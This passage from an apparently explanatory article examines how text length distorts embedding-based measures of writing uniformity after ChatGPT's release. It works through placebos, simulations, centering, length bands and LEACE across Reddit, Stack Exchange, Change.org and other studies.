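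For right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives, the placebo series had a correlation of 0.97 with the real one. In a sample of 915,225 comments, the difference between their jump in December 2022 and that of left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal was 0.0089 with the real comments and 0.0072 with the placebo, so the placebo reproduced 81% of the difference.

This may overstate the effect of length itself, because short and long comments also tend to differ in content. A ten-word comment may be a joke or a brief reply, while a long one is more likely to contain an argument.

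### A simulation with fixed content

Liu and Shu removed this difference with a simulation. They took 8,000 comments of at least 200 words and embedded each at 13 lengths, from its first 3 words to its first 200. For every group and month, they sampled 1,000 comments from this pool and cut them to lengths drawn from the real comments of that group and month. Topics and authors therefore differed between groups and months only by chance. The table compares the asymmetry in the real comments with that in the simulation.

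| Encoder | Real comments | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.0089 | 0.0069 |
| BGE | 0.0151 | 0.0144 |
| mpnet | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |

The simulation reproduced 78% of the asymmetry for DeBERTa, close to the placebo's 81%. The simulation is imperfect because the opening words of a long comment are not a typical short comment, but the placebo uses real short comments. The agreement between the two methods is therefore strong evidence that length produced most of the result.

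In a second simulation, one group's comments became 30% shorter over the first two years and then stayed at that length, while the other group's comments never changed in length. Nothing happened in December 2022, yet the analysis found a significant positive difference at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa, 70% with BGE and 10% with mpnet.

Even when length did not change, 10% to 15% of runs gave a significant result, compared with the nominal rate of 5%. The original asymmetry had p = 0.021 in the sample, which is weak evidence from a test that gives false positives this often, even if the measure is sound.

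### Which directions carry the effect

The mean cosine can also be split by direction. For n vectors of length 1 with average m, a direction v contributes

(n(m · v)² − w) / (n − 1)

where w is the average squared component along v. The contributions of all perpendicular directions add up to the mean cosine. Liu and Shu used the principal directions of all comments, computed around the origin, and found that the leading one contributed 99.9% of the mean cosine under DeBERTa.

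This figure is weak evidence about the effect of text length. In a narrow cone, the leading direction around the origin is mostly the average vector, which determines the mean cosine. The share was 94.4% even under mpnet, whose cosines barely change with text length.

The breakdown of the asymmetry by direction is better evidence. The leading direction accounted for 0.0065 of the 0.0089 asymmetry under DeBERTa, and the next four accounted for 0.0022. The leading direction's monthly contribution also correlated at 0.78 with the average logarithm of comment length.

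Deleting the leading direction did not fix the measure. The estimated asymmetry became 15.1 standard deviations when the series started in 2019 and −2.3 when it started in 2021. Centering was also unreliable. After centering, DeBERTa's mean cosine for the truncated comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. The average embedding is close to those of mid-length comments, so subtracting it leaves very short comments with one shared offset and very long comments with another.

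### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

Liu and Shu repeated the analysis on 575,000 answers posted from January 2018 to March 2024 on eight sites of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. After ChatGPT's release, answers grew longer on two technical sites, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. The table gives the jumps in DeBERTa's mean cosine after November 2022, in standard deviations of each site's monthly values. The last column gives the jump left after they removed the part of the series that the placebo predicted.

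| Site | Real answers | Length-only placebo | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 1.62 | 1.90 | −0.32 |
| Unix & Linux | 1.63 | 2.09 | −0.05 |

Without the placebo, these jumps would look like clear evidence that ChatGPT had made technical writing more uniform. A similar result had appeared on Reddit because comments stopped getting shorter.

The placebo did not fully match the real series on every site. Their median correlation across the eight sites was 0.63, much lower than for the conservatives on Reddit. The direction of the length effect also varied with the encoder and the text. With mpnet, similarity fell with length up to about 40 words. With BGE, similarity was nearly flat across lengths on these answers, although it had risen steeply with length on Reddit comments. Researchers therefore cannot correct for length by assuming that longer texts always score higher.

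### How many other studies are exposed

Liu and Shu then looked for studies that use embeddings to measure uniformity or diversity. They found 31, including Liu's original paper, and judged from each study's methods whether length could distort its results. The table shows how many they rated at medium risk or higher.

| Encoder | Studies comparing groups | Studies comparing periods |
|---|---|---|
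| Language model without similarity training | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Sentence encoder | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Even with a good encoder, studies that compare periods risk mistaking changes in text length for converging opinion, because length often drifts over time. Only one of the 12 such studies centers its embeddings, and Liu and Shu found none that adjusts the similarity itself for length.

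The search behind the census was not exhaustive, four ratings rest on incomplete information, and all the ratings are Liu and Shu's own judgments. A high rating means that the conditions for an artifact are present, not that the study's result is wrong.

The petition site Change.org illustrates the difficulty. It gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool for drafting petitions eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to measure the tool's effect. The tool raised the mean cosine between petitions by 0.056, from 0.240, but it also lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110.

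The comparison with Australia is good evidence that the tool caused both changes, but it doesn't show why the cosine rose. The rise may come from the extra length, from a style that one AI model gave to thousands of petitions, or from both. A real loss of variety is plausible, since Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in those eleven weeks. A length-only placebo built from petitions that predate the tool would show how much of the rise length could explain.

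Exposure also varies between results within a study. Liu and Shu list *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) among the exposed studies, but its main finding is that unverified reviews on Trustpilot gave lower star ratings after OpenAI released new models or cut prices. That finding is based on star ratings, which errors in cosine similarity cannot affect.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) is the study that centers its embeddings. It covers 61,565 programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site. Burtch compared the programs within each contest using weighted counts of short word sequences, which capture details such as variable names, and embeddings from a model trained to search code, which capture the approach. After ChatGPT's release, the programs grew more alike in wording, but their approaches showed no significant change.

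Length could still have affected the result for wording, since long texts can score as more alike even when the vectors are plain word counts. But Burtch has other evidence of convergence. Programmers often set a seed, an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable, and by May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42.

### Measures based on words

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) avoided embeddings in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They scored the complexity of each text and measured how much the scores varied between texts. After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts. They also had language models polish human-written texts, which reduced the variance by 21% to 50%.

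*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found no such narrowing in 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied on measures designed to stay stable across text lengths, such as the share of distinct words within a moving window. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021 but returned to their historical level in 2026.

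These findings conflict less directly than they seem to. Papers can each use a varied vocabulary and still resemble one another, so shared phrasing is the most direct measure of uniformity among those Kosch and colleagues used.

Text length can distort word-based measures too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that longer texts tended to score as less diverse on many common measures, so it cut all texts to the same length as a crude control. Liu's original paper had also reported that word entropy, a measure of how varied a comment's vocabulary is, varied less between comments after 2022, especially on the right. Liu later found that the monthly spread of entropy on the right correlated at 0.98 with the spread of comment lengths. Among comments of similar length, the decline was the same on the left and the right.

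### How centering can reverse a real effect

A correction for crowding can also damage a sound result. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned each writer to work alone, with access to one story idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. For each story, they computed the cosine between its embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in the same group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to up to five raised it by 0.72.

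Liu and Shu embedded the stories again with their three encoders. Measured by ordinary cosines, stories in the group with one AI idea were 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations more alike than stories by people working alone. The effect appeared even under DeBERTa, because random assignment removes most other differences between the groups. But it does not remove differences that the AI ideas themselves cause, and stories in the AI groups were 10% to 17% longer. After a control for length, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations on a related measure (p = 0.06), so length may account for part of the effect.

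They then subtracted the average story embedding from each story's embedding and rescaled the results to length 1, as cosine similarity does. The effect changed sign under every encoder, to −0.39 for BGE, −0.30 for DeBERTa and −0.23 for mpnet, so by this measure AI ideas had made the stories more varied.

Six hypothetical stories show how this can happen. Four are AI-assisted, with two at each of the positions listed, and two are by people working alone. The average of all six is (10, 0, 0).

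| | AI-assisted stories | Stories by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | (10, −1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) | (10, 2, 1.2) and (10, 2, −1.2) |
| After centering | (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) | (0, 2, 1.2) and (0, 2, −1.2) |
| Largest distance within the group | 2 | 2.4 |
| Mean cosine before centering | 0.987 | 0.973 |
| Mean cosine after centering | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The AI-assisted stories are closer together, and the original cosines reflect this. But they make up two thirds of the collection, so the overall average lies nearer to them and their centered vectors are short. Two AI-assisted stories that are 2 apart therefore form an angle of 90 degrees when measured from the average. The other two stories are 2.4 apart but farther from the average, so they form an angle of only 62 degrees. Because cosine depends only on the angle, centering makes the AI-assisted stories look less similar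 than the others.

The real stories had the same features. Two thirds came from the AI groups, and the centered vectors of AI-assisted stories were shorter. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared distance from the average of the others in its group, without rescaling after centering, the original effect returned at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. Centering alone cannot change these distances, because it subtracts the same vector from every story.

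### Comparing texts of similar length

To correct for length on Reddit, Liu and Shu rely on comparing each comment only with others of similar length. They sorted the comments into five bands, split at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed the mean cosine within each band, and averaged the five results with equal weight. This keeps a month from scoring lower just because it has more short comments. The table gives the asymmetry between the two groups in standard deviations of the monthly values, for series starting in 2019.

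| Measure | DeBERTa | BGE | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean cosine | 3.96 | 2.63 | 0.67 |
| Centered and rescaled | 8.87 | 3.28 | 1.59 |
| Within length bands | 1.09 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Only the value of 3.96 was significant at the 5% level. With length bands, DeBERTa showed no significant asymmetry, although its cosines were as crowded as before, so controlling for length mattered more than changing the encoder.

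The length bands protect this comparison. Liu recommends the measure partly because it is equivalent to a mean squared distance, which doesn't change when all the vectors shift by the same amount, and so does not depend on the shared direction. But the ordinary mean cosine is also equivalent to a mean squared distance, and it failed. Scaling each vector to length 1 shrinks its individual part when the shared part is relatively large, so the shared direction still affects the distances.

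The length bands control for length imperfectly, since the top band includes every text of 86 words or more. Liu also ran a length-only placebo on the banded measure. Its correlation with the real series was 0.36 under DeBERTa, 0.41 under BGE and 0.17 under mpnet, all far below the original 0.97.

Liu's new estimate for right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives is a jump of 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48. That interval excludes the original measure's estimate of 0.96, so a jump that large is unlikely. But the comparison between the two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.5 standard deviations or more, so its null result is weak evidence against smaller ones. When the series start in 2021, both left-leaning and right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives show a jump, and it is larger for the left, so a change in the forum is a likelier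 explanation than ideology.

Left-leaning and right-leaning comments became more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and this change did remain after the corrections. Liu and Shu computed the squared distance between the two camps' average embeddings within each length band. In r/AskConservatives, it fell from 0.0145 to 0.0018. All three encoders show the decline there, and a length-only placebo never produced a distance above 0.001. Why the camps converged is unknown.

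Length bands do not control for shared topics. Liu and Shu found that similarity between comments from different discussions rose around 30 major political events and returned to normal within six weeks. Most of the rise lay along a single direction in each week's embeddings. They interpret this direction as the week's main topic. A busy news year can therefore look like a loss of variety even if people disagree as much as before.

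Liu and Shu chose their corrections after seeing the artifact, and they examined only two platforms. They did not adjust for the large number of estimates they report, so they present the surviving results as descriptions of these texts. Researchers can reduce the first problem by fixing their measures in advance. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a study of story writing, did this with several encoders and several measures of shared wording.

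### Removing a known influence from the embeddings

Another approach changes the embeddings themselves. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, studied collections in which a text's source or language dominated its similarity to other texts. They used LEACE, an existing method that replaces each embedding x with

x̃ = Px + b

The matrix P removes all linear correlation with a known label while changing the embeddings as little as possible, and b keeps their overall average unchanged. If the label records which of two languages a text is in, both languages then have the same average embedding.

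Some gains were very large. In searches across German and Italian summaries of Swiss court cases, multilingual E5-large ranked the same case in the other language first 17.5% of the time before the change and 82.6% after. Sorting newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills by policy area also improved with all ten encoders. The same transformation did not noticeably lower the scores of two encoders on unrelated benchmarks.

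The method needs a label for every text, and it can remove wanted content if the label is related to the text's subject. Text length could serve as the label, since word counts are always available, but Fan and colleagues did not test this. Length would probably be harder to remove than language, because LEACE removes only linear relationships and the centered DeBERTa cosines were high for both very short and very long comments. Even if short and long texts had the same average embedding afterwards, the long ones could still lie closer together.
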